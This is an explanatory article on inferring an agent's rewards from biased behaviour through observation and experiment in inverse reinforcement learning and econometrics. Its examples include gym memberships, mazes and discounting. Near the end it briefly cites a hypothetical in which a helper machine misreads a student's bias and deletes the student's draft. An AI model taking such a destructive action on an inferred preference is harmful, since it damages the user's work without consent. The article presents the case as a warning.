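# Inferring an agent's preferences when its decisions are biased: passive observation and experimental intervention

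## What does it mean to infer an agent's preferences by observation or by experiment?

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person, animal or machine wants from what it does. This is difficult because behaviour also depends on what the agent believes and how it makes decisions. Someone who pays for a gym membership and then stays at home may dislike exercise, may have expected better equipment, or may value exercise but keep putting it off. Data on such behaviour are passive if the observer only records it and does not choose the circumstances. In an intervention, the observer changes the circumstances and watches what the agent does next.

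Economists and computer scientists came to the problem separately. Economists call it dynamic discrete choice and usually want to predict how people would respond to an untried tax or rule. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from behaviour, often so that engineers can train a machine on a task whose goal they cannot write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that their mathematics has largely converged. Both mostly assume that an agent maximises something, with some randomness, which causes problems when the agent departs from this systematically.

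### Rewards, policies and planners

The formal problem starts from an environment, which consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probabilities with which each action leads to a new state. This is a Markov decision process without a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and represents what the agent wants. A policy π is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state.

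A function p that turns reward functions into policies connects R to π. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call p the planner; others call it the "behavioural model". It contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π, and the observer's problem is to find the compatible pair that produced the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot single out this pair, so the observer also needs a normative assumption. This is an assumption about what counts as the agent's preference or as its error, and behaviour cannot establish it.

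Much of IRL uses a Boltzmann-rational planner, in which the agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(λQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and acting well afterwards, and λ sets how closely the agent follows those values. With λ = 1 and two actions, the agent takes an action worth 1 less than the alternative about 27% of the time, and an action worth 5 less under 1% of the time. Large mistakes are therefore rare under this planner, which is reasonable if mistakes are occasional slips but wrong if they are habits. If an agent makes the same large mistake every day, an observer who relies on this planner will infer that the agent wants the result.

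Authors differ on where to model how the agent discounts delayed rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the discount factor in the environment, and so treat it as known. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, include discounting in the behavioural model. The second convention is more useful for biased agents because it treats discounting like any other feature of the planner, which the observer can be wrong about.

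### How agents weigh the future

A discount function gives the weight an agent puts on a reward t steps away. The weights below use the sample parameters γ = 0.9 for exponential discounting, k = 1 for hyperbolic, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 for quasi-hyperbolic, and a horizon of n = 1 for bounded planning.

| Discount function | Weight at delay t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
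| Exponential | γ^t | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kt) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Bounded planning | 1 up to t = n, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bounded planning is the most extreme kind of myopia, in which the agent ignores all consequences beyond a short horizon. The quasi-hyperbolic form gives the present special weight and treats all later times almost alike. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, adopted this form because it approximates the hyperbolic curve and keeps most of the convenience of the exponential one.

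Only exponential discounting, γ^t, multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, γ, for each further step of delay. With weights of 1/(1+t), one more step halves the weight of a reward due now but takes only a twelfth off the weight of a reward due in ten steps. An agent with these weights can prefer the larger and later of two distant rewards, then switch to the smaller one as both come near. Skalse and Abate restate a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s, which is that exponential discounting is the only kind under which an agent's ranking of future reward streams never changes merely because time has passed.

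### The gym example

Skalse and Abate illustrate the reversal with a gym example. The agent first either buys a membership, for a reward of −1, or goes home. If it buys one, it then either exercises, for a reward of −16 and a further reward of 30 one step later, or goes home. Going home gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

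At the start, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefit is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The preference reverses because the weight on the effort has risen from a half to one, while the weight on the benefit has risen only from a third to a half.

The agent's response to this depends on another feature of its planner. A resolute agent keeps its initial ranking, so it buys the membership and exercises. At each step, a naive agent works out the best plan from that point and takes the plan's first action, without considering whether it will carry out the rest. It buys the membership but then goes home, so it pays 1 and gets no benefit. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. It foresees that it would not exercise,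 so it never buys the membership.

The same reward and discount functions thus yield three patterns of behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of agent act alike under exponential discounting. Some algebra added to their example shows why. With discount weights γ^t, the plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) at the start, where the term in brackets is the value of exercising after the purchase. If the plan is worth starting, that term is positive, so the agent will finish the plan.

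Sophistication, or awareness of one's own bias, does not always bring behaviour closer to rationality. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue, 1999) analyses people with present bias who must do something exactly once. Naive people put off activities with immediate costs and do activities with immediate rewards too soon. Sophistication reduces the procrastination but makes the haste worse. An observer therefore cannot rely on a single pattern of behaviour to detect self-knowledge. With the gym, self-knowledge leads a person to stay away, as someone with no interest in exercise also would.

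### Identification and estimation

Inference can fail in two ways: the observer may have too little data, which is a problem of estimation, or no amount of that kind of data could settle the question, which is a problem of identification. Rawat and Rust treat identification as the question of whether a function can be inverted. The function maps discounting, reward and beliefs to a policy, and inverting it would recover a single set of these causes from the policy. Estimation uses finite samples of states and actions, from which econometricians usually compute the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Armstrong and Mindermann set estimation aside by assuming that the observer already knows the policy perfectly.

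The gym example shows the difference, though this calculation is again an addition to the published example. Suppose that members are naive, discount hyperbolically and choose in the Boltzmann-rational way with λ = 1. Exercising is worth −1 to them and going home is worth 0, so about 27% exercise. The standard error of the observed share is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 independent members and 0.44 with 10,000. As the sample grows, the estimated log-odds of exercising converge to −1, the difference in value between the two actions. That value could come from a cost of 16 and either a benefit of 30 at half weight or a benefit of 15 at full weight. We cannot tell these two explanations apart by watching more members exercise or go home. Both belong to the identified set, which contains every reward, or every pair of reward and bias, that fits the data equally well.

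Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh note that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four states express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment they consider. Identification therefore means finding a single answer up to such rescaling. Adding a constant is safe in their setting because the process never ends, but in the gym example a positive constant would favour whichever course lasts longer. Potential shaping can cause problems. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, and doesn't change the policy of an exponentially discounting agent. Rawat and Rust stress that this holds only while the transition probabilities stay the same, so a shaped reward can predict the wrong behaviour in a new environment.

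An observer can shrink the identified set by making stronger assumptions or by collecting data from interventions. A typical assumption in econometrics is an exclusion restriction, which says that some variable changes future payoffs but not the current one. For example, if a medical check-up next month raised the benefit of exercise without making today's session any easier, how gym-goers responded to its date would be evidence of how they weigh the future.

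### What an observer can change

To extend the gym example again, suppose three agents all decline the membership. The first is Skalse and Abate's sophisticated hyperbolic agent, which gets a benefit of 30 from exercise. The second gets the same benefit but is myopic. It looks only one step ahead, so from the start it sees the effort and not the benefit. The third doesn't discount the future, but its benefit is only 10. An observer can't distinguish these agents from passive data on purchases, but can do so through interventions, which fall into five types according to what the observer changes.

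The experimenter can change the *dynamics*, meaning which states the agent starts in or can reach, while holding the payoffs in each state fixed. Handing out memberships puts all three agents at the gym door. The myopic agent now sees the benefit and exercises, at a value of −16 + 30 = 14, while the other two go home. Amin and Singh give an example with a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x may care only about x, or may also care somewhat about square y. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter moves the walls. If the agent settles for y once x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y has value for it, and the distances help the experimenter estimate how much.

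The observer can change the *payoffs* by adding a known amount to an outcome or subtracting one, while keeping the layout and dates fixed. At the gym door, the hyperbolic agent needs a payment of just over 1 to exercise, and the patient agent needs just over 6. A hyperbolic agent with a benefit of 20 would also need just over 6, so the payment doesn't show how much an agent values exercise. A payment at a single moment measures only the discounted total, not its separate parts.

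An intervention on *information* tells the agent something, or hides it, while leaving the real dynamics, payoffs and options unchanged. The three agents in the example already know everything relevant, so new information would not change their choices. It would change the choice of someone who stays away because they believe the benefit is 10 when it is 30. Economists often rule such people out by assuming rational expectations, meaning that agents' beliefs match the true probabilities. Interventions on information matter most where that assumption is doubtful. In practice, a single intervention can change both information and payoffs. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who replaces the outcome of a user's choice with a failure. The user loses a payoff and also receives evidence that the option is poor.

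To vary the timing, the observer moves the whole choice nearer or further off while keeping the amounts, their order and the gaps between them the same. The observer then asks for a binding answer. The hyperbolic agent refuses to exercise now, because −16 + 30/2 = −1, but agrees to exercise one step from now, because −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. No exponential agent would change its answer, since the delay multiplies every term by the same factor. The patient agent refuses both times. The myopic agent agrees to exercise now but refuses to exercise later, because the benefit then falls beyond its planning horizon.

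The observer can change the agent's later options by adding or removing future choices, while leaving the payoffs of the remaining ones unchanged. Suppose the gym sells, at the same price of 1, a contract that obliges the buyer to exercise. The sophisticated hyperbolic agent, which declined the ordinary membership, now buys, because the plan is worth 1 to it once it cannot back out. The other two still decline. Laibson built his model of saving around such a commitment device, an asset whose owner must start a sale one period before receiving the money. He notes that only people whose preferences are inconsistent over time will choose commitment for its own sake. A naive agent also has inconsistent preferences, but it would pay nothing extra to be bound because it expects to exercise anyway.

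A free membership and a binding contract are enough to tell the three agents apart, but only because there were so few candidates. Every intervention also assumes that the agent keeps the same reward function and planner in the altered situation, since otherwise the second observation would be about a different agent.

### Systems that learn from what people do

The distinction between observation and experiment matters in practice because designers increasingly build AI systems that learn what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust describe a route planner that Google fitted to 110 million trips from Google Maps. Recommender systems commonly learn from clicks and viewing time, which can leave users significantly worse off, according to *Behavior Latticing* (2026). *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares such a platform to a host who sees a guest eating more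 chips than the guest would like, concludes that the guest wants chips, and brings more. More data of the same kind will not correct the host's mistake, but moving the bowl out of reach and seeing whether the guest objects might. Biechy and colleagues argue that language models raise the same issue, because developers train them on people's choices between answers and treat those choices as a faithful record of preference. An AI system in regular contact with its users is well placed to run small experiments like moving the bowl, but the contact may itself alter the preferences being measured. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) contends that people partly form their preferences during such interactions. If so, the system helps produce the evidence it learns from.

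## How much does a rational agent reveal when watched, and how much more under experiment?

Most of the theory deals with an agent that makes no systematic mistakes, which is the easiest case for an observer. Even when the agent always acts optimally and the observer knows its environment and discount factor and sees what it does in every state, the observer cannot recover the reward function, and more observation of the same kind does not help.

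### What an optimal policy rules out

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, derived the exact condition that a reward must meet to fit an optimal policy. In the form that Amin and Singh give it, R lists the reward for arriving in each state, P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π is the same matrix under the observed policy π. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

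(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + ⋯. This is the discounted total reward the agent collects from each state onward if it follows its policy. Multiplying it by P_a gives the value of taking action a once and then returning to the policy. The inequality therefore means that departing from the policy once would not increase the agent's discounted total reward in any state.

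Each combination of state and action contributes one row to the inequality. Each row is linear in R, so it restricts the possible rewards to one side of a flat surface through the origin. If the observer also assumes a lowest and a highest possible reward, the rewards that satisfy every row form a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. If the bounds allow R = 0, this reward always satisfies the inequality because it makes both sides equal. An agent with zero reward everywhere is indifferent between all actions, so it could have done anything, including what the observer saw.

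An invented example with two states, fit and unfit, shows how little the condition can exclude. Each day a person either exercises, which makes them fit the next day, or rests, which makes them unfit. If the person always exercises, the condition reduces to R(fit) ≥ R(unfit), whatever the discount factor. If both rewards lie between −1 and 1, the possible pairs form a square, and half of its area satisfies the condition.

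To choose among the consistent rewards, Ng and Russell favored one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards. Amin and Singh describe such rules as heuristics because they pick a point in the polytope of consistent rewards without shrinking it. If the penalty is too heavy, the rule picks the zero reward.

### What occasional mistakes add

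A perfectly optimal agent reveals which action is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more, because how often it takes a worse action depends on how much worse that action is.

Since John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines, econometricians have used a model in which the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers instead suppose that the agent maximises its reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards it for varying its actions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce the same choice probabilities and records of behaviour if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution at the matching scale. So if a person skips exercise one day in five, the observer cannot tell whether they had a good reason on those days or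 merely slipped.

With the scale of the randomness set to 1, both models give π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the value of being in state s. The frequencies of the actions therefore reveal the differences in Q between actions in the same state. But Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the frequencies do not show how it divides between the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turn this into a theorem. Pick any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

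R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ and the sum runs over all next states. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and so n numbers remain free.

The freedom to choose v is the same as the freedom to apply potential shaping. Shaping doesn't change the policy because it lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that, for given transitions and a given discount factor, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by shaping.

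Suppose the person from the earlier example, who is either fit or unfit, exercises on 80% of days in both states, and γ = 0.9. The log-odds of exercising are then log 4, or about 1.39. Let e be the immediate reward from exercising and f the reward from a day of being fit, and set the rewards from resting and from being unfit to 0. The person will behave the same way tomorrow whether fit or not, so being fit tomorrow is worth exactly f more than being unfit. The log-odds of exercising today are therefore e + 0.9f, and every pair of values for which this sum is 1.39 fits the record perfectly. The table gives three such pairs, and its last two columns show how often a person with each pair of rewards would exercise if circumstances changed.

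| Person | e (exercising) | f (being fit) | Exercises now | If an injury keeps them unfit | If γ were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys exercise, indifferent to fitness | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Indifferent to exercise, enjoys fitness | 0 | 1.54 | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Dislikes exercise, values fitness highly | −7.61 | 10 | 80% | 0.05% | 7% |

These are very different people, but a record of their present habits cannot tell them apart.

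### Settling the matter by assumption

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with what Kang calls an anchor action, an approach that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. The observer assumes that the reward of one action in each state is known, usually 0. The frequency of that action then determines the value of every state, and the other rewards follow. In Rust's bus study, the anchor action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

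Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is right as long as the transitions stay the same, but an anchor can be relied on to predict behaviour in a new environment only if it is true of the agent. In the exercise example, setting the reward for resting to 0 in both states forces f to be 0 and so selects the first row of the table. If the person belongs in the third row, the observer will predict that an injury would not change how much they exercise, when in fact they would almost stop.

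Another common assumption is that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action, which makes e equal to 0 and selects the second row. Cao and colleagues work out when this assumption leaves a single answer, up to a constant. If transitions are deterministic, call two states linked when the agent can reach either one from the same state by choosing different actions. The assumption is sufficient if chains of these links connect all the states. The exercise example meets this condition because an unfit person can become fit or stay unfit. The same record therefore yields different preferences under the two standard assumptions, with no uncertainty under either.

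A method may also make the assumption implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that a large family of IRL methods based on maximum entropy treats the agent as myopic, because they make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. These methods also select the first row when applied to the person who exercises on 80% of days.

Adversarial IRL (2017) is designed to separate reward from shaping using the data. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from those of a policy that is learning to imitate the expert. The classifier's score has one term for the reward of the current state and another for shaping. Kang shows that even if training succeeds completely and transitions are deterministic, the score equals log π(a|s), which contains no more information than the choice frequencies. Recovering a reward from this score requires four conditions: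 the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

Kang's note also presents a framework that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues published in 2025 for estimating rewards from a fixed log by gradient descent. The framework has to correct a bias in the obvious measure of error, which squares a prediction based on a single recorded next state and so adds a variance term that does not shrink as the log grows. Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, but a log of past behaviour doesn't supply them. An experimenter who could return the system to the same state could collect them, so experiment helps with estimation as well as identification.

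Watching is sometimes enough even without an anchor or the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues consider a task with a known end, in which the reward for each state and action stays the same throughout. Suppose the person in the exercise example knows that tomorrow is worth nothing to them either way. Their log-odds of exercising are then e today and were e + 0.9f yesterday, so the difference is 0.9f, which gives f. In general, every state must be reachable after some common number of steps, the agent's possible courses of action must divide its time among the states in enough different ways, and the observer must know what the final state is worth to the agent. The observer also has to collect many short records rather than one long one, because behaviour now depends on the date.

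Whether to rely on such assumptions often depends on whether an experiment is available. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Because the tax had varied very little, economists could not estimate the effect of a lower tax directly from past behaviour. They instead estimated consumers' preferences with a structural model, simulated alternative taxes, and found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could increase welfare and revenue and reduce emissions. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the assumptions used to identify the preferences.

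### Ambiguity that an experiment can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about rewards that experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can remove. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if both lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. The harmless rescaling described earlier always gives an equivalent reward. They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability, and they include in it the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability is the ambiguity that remains when several rewards that are not equivalent fit the behaviour seen in one experiment.

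To remove the harmless part, they rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They then count an algorithm as successful if it finds the rescaled reward of every agent whose reward is not constant. They exclude agents with constant rewards because such an agent might behave exactly like some other agent. With two states and rewards that depend only on the state, knowing which state is better determines the rescaled reward, which is 1 for that state and 0 for the other. If a third state's reward lies between these, the algorithm must also find its value.

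With their algorithm, an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will can answer this question. The agent has two actions, and the experimenter decides where each leads.

The experimenter first looks for the best state by pairing off the states in one environment. In each state, the agent can either stay or move to the partner state, and its choice reveals which of the two is at least as good as the other. One environment holds up to d/2 pairs, where d is the number of states, so keeping only the chosen state from each pair halves the list of candidates each round. After about log₂ d rounds, only the best state is left. Repeating the procedure but keeping the rejected states finds the worst.

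In every other state s, the agent now chooses between staying in s and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. If the agent takes the gamble, R(s) is at most αR_min + (1 − α)R_max, and if it stays, R(s) is at least that much. The experimenter then changes α and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values for R(s) each time. Each state has its own α, so all the searches run in parallel.

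Recovering the rescaled reward to within ε takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments in total. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, simple counting gives about seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles. These 20 environments would determine all 100 rewards to within that error, which a single environment might never do.

The design also works for any γ, by a short argument that Amin and Singh do not pursue. Each choice is between constant streams of reward that begin at the same time, or a gamble between such streams, so the agent never has to trade an early reward against a later one. Over a finite stretch of time, the answers would also be the same for an agent that discounts hyperbolically. The test does require the agent to value a gamble at its expected reward. An agent that dislikes risk will refuse gambles that are better on average, and the experimenter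 will then overestimate the reward of the safe state.

### When only some environments are available

Few experimenters can freely set the probabilities with which an agent moves between states. Amin and Singh therefore consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments and can run only a limited number of trials. Each trial adds linear constraints that define a polytope of possible rewards, and the rewards that remain are those in the intersection of all the polytopes. A good trial eliminates a large part of the remaining set.

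Before each trial, the experimenter computes how much volume each available environment would remove from the polytope in the worst case, over all the rewards still possible and all the optimal policies the agent might follow. The greedy rule is to pick the environment with the largest worst-case gain. This works well because the volume removed has diminishing returns, meaning that an observation never removes more after other observations than it would have before them. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that if the best possible strategy can guarantee to remove a volume V* in n trials, the greedy rule comes within ε of V* in n·ln(V*/ε) trials.

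They tested the rule on simulated agents in mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where the experimenter could only add and remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The agents were exactly optimal with a discount factor of 0.8. The error was the largest gap between the true and estimated reward on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. Computing the greedy rule exactly was impractical, so before each trial the program sampled ten candidate mazes and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards.

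| Method | Trials | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Better of two random ways to choose mazes | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze error is a best case for passive observation, the lowest that Amin and Singh obtained from 100 random mazes and a range of settings for the penalty in Ng and Russell's rule. It was still above 5 on a scale of 10, so the method badly misjudged at least one square. Most of the improvement came from using several mazes, since even random ones brought the error below 1. Choosing the mazes well mattered more than the averages suggest. An error of 0.97 is about as large as one of the small rewards, so the estimate could miss such a square, but an error of 0.27 is small enough to tell a reward of 1 from none. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, presumably because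 typical random mazes added little new information.

These results all come from simulated agents that satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly, so they measure the value of choosing environments, not how well the method would work on people or mice. Kleine Buening and colleagues later studied the same problem, calling it environment design for IRL. Their learner also picks each new environment based on the demonstrations it has already seen.

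### Two environments or two discount factors

Amin and Singh's agents are exactly optimal, so each environment yields only inequalities and many environments are needed. A Boltzmann-rational agent yields equations, so two environments can be enough. The last two columns of the exercise table illustrate this. After an injury that keeps the person unfit, exercise has no further consequences, so the log-odds of exercising equal e. Before the injury they were e + 0.9f, so the two observations together determine e and f. Changing the discount factor to γ = 0.5 instead also works, because the log-odds become e + 0.5f, which provides the second equation.

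Cao and colleagues prove the general version. The observer can choose a value function for each of the two environments, but both choices must give the same reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping. Suppose the observer shapes the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second. If only trivial potentials produce the same altered reward in both, the reward is identified up to a constant. If nontrivial potentials also do, identification fails.

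This condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can verify. It uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a, formed by placing I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where the superscripts number the environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

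The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown, which is the value of a state in one of the two environments. It has a row for each state-action pair, because the two formulas for R(s,a) must agree there. The rank is the number of independent equations, so a rank of 2|S| − 1 leaves one degree of freedom, the constant that no behaviour can reveal. The exercise example has four unknowns, and the rank is three with either the injury or the new discount factor.

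If the two environments have the same transitions and differ only in the discount factor, the test is simpler. We choose a reference action, subtract every other action's transition matrix from its matrix, and stack the differences into one matrix. The reward is identifiable if this matrix has rank |S| − 1, which means that the agent's actions must lead to sufficiently different places. If they all led to the same place, the agent's patience would have no effect on its choices. An experimenter can't give a person a new discount factor, but can get the same effect as lowering γ by adding a known chance that the task will end after each step, provided that nothing of value follows.

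Rolland and colleagues checked their conditions in simulations. With 18 states, five actions and random transitions, the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 cases. In a grid of 100 squares, moves went astray with a strength of 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and this difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Varying only the discount factor also worked.

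Even an identified reward can be hard to estimate. Cao and colleagues note that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the observed frequencies become large errors in the estimated reward. For the second person in the table, f = 1.54. If the observer sees 10,000 independent choices under each of two discount factors, the standard error of the estimate of f is about 0.08 when the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but about 0.35 when they are 0.9 and 0.8, although the rank condition holds in both cases. Because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix, Rolland and colleagues supply a stricter version of their test for use when the transition matrices are estimated.

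Some rewards stay hidden no matter how many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this whenever the environments contain an exogenous variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine, but they can't cause it, so an extra reward on sunny days doesn't affect their choices. To detect that reward, the observer would have to make the weather respond to the person's actions, or ask the person.

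That matters less if the aim is only to predict behaviour, because an unseen reward for sunshine won't affect behaviour in a new environment either, as long as the weather remains beyond the person's control. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this aim, which holds when observing the agent in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a grid with changing winds, they could not identify the reward, but after observing experts under four wind distributions they could predict optimal behaviour under others.

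They found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. The model had 400 states, and the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 required. Even so, data from two levels of volatility in productivity were enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a third, much higher level. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly, with no unknown constant.

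None of these theorems requires the observer to cause the change. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single agent in an environment that varies over time would work as well, as long as its reward stays fixed and it adapts to each change. Records from before and after an injury are passive data, but they provide the same two equations as an experiment. An experimenter, however, can choose a change that comfortably satisfies the rank condition, and has some assurance that the person's reward did not change along with the circumstances.

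### Adding a known reward

The experiments so far altered the dynamics or the discounting. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also varies the payoffs. In its setup, a machine acts for a person in a series of tasks. In each task, the person wants to maximise the sum of a known reward for that task and an unknown personal reward that stays the same across tasks. When parking a car, for example, the task reward is for getting into the space, and the unknown reward covers courtesy towards other drivers, including not boxing them in.

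If the machine can choose the tasks, it can identify the person's rewards quickly. One state serves as a reference with a reward of 0. In every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state for good. The machine adds a known amount to each state's reward and observes whether the person stays. Staying shows that the person's own reward for the state plus the added amount is at least 0, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. By changing the amounts, the machine can run a binary search on all the states at once, which finds every reward to within ε in O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, however many states there are.

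The known task reward also sets a scale, which was arbitrary in Amin and Singh's earlier setting because doubling all the rewards had no effect on the agent's behaviour. If a person gives up 3 units of task reward to avoid a state, that choice shows how bad the state is in those units. Only a constant added to all the rewards remains unknown.

Known payments cannot remove every ambiguity, though. Potential shaping changes the discounted total reward of every course of action from a given starting state by the same amount, and adding the same payment to both versions of the reward doesn't alter this. In the exercise example, paying p for each session raises the log-odds of exercising by p for all three people in the table. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the dynamics or the discounting. Amin and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the person's own reward depends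 only on the state.

Even under that assumption, an experimenter who cannot change the environment can fail to learn anything. Amin and colleagues study a machine that can set the task reward but not the transitions. If every policy leads the person to spend the same share of time in each state, no task reward will change what they can achieve, and their choices reveal nothing. Identifying the person's reward requires policies that differ in every direction in which the reward could vary, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the policies differ more.

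In practice a machine must usually take tasks as they come, so Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose them. They count a mistake whenever the machine's policy falls short of the person's optimum by more than ε. After each mistake, the person demonstrates what they would have done. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid containing all the reward functions still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the reward functions on one side of a cut through the centre, and the algorithm draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown reward values, it makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes. In the worst case, any algorithm must make at least a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε).

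Control over the tasks can make a large difference. For ten unknown rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the explicit bound in their proof is about 1,065 mistakes, while a machine that chose its own tasks could finish the binary search in four. The first figure is an upper limit for an adversarial sequence of tasks, and an ordinary sequence might cause far fewer mistakes. If the same task keeps coming back, the machine can copy a single demonstration from then on, making no more mistakes but learning nothing more about what the person wants.

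### The planner behind the results

Each of these results assumes that the observer already knows how the agent plans. Ng and Russell's inequality assumes an agent that never errs, while the equations of Cao and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known amount of randomness and known exponential discounting. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if a different, suitably curved function replaces the entropy bonus, but leave open whether this makes the model fit real behaviour better. They also acknowledge that empirical work in economics often rejects simple reward functions and finds behavioural biases.

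Experiments like these may not reveal that the observer has assumed the wrong planner. Suppose the person in the exercise example has present bias, with β = 0.6, and values a day of fitness at f = 10. The log-odds of exercising are e + 0.6γf, because the person gives everything after today only 60% of its normal weight. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and compares two values of γ will conclude that fitness is worth 6. Observations after an injury, when the log-odds equal e, will fit that conclusion exactly.

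## Why does an unknown bias make the reward harder to infer?

An observer who overlooks present bias may put the value of a day of fitness at 6 when it is really 10. The error is moderate because the observer is right about everything else in the person's planner, but an observer who knows nothing about the planner can't tell whether the person likes being fit at all.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would blame the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. But the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. An observer who models mistakes as random cannot tell which account is right. Assuming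 the wrong bias can also do harm. An observer who attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine designed to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

The difficulty comes from not knowing the bias, since a known bias can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice near a hole, where a rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

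### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. They choose the planner that returns π for every reward. This works because they count any function from rewards to policies as a planner, including functions that do not optimize for the reward.

They then describe three pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour at all, which they call degenerate:

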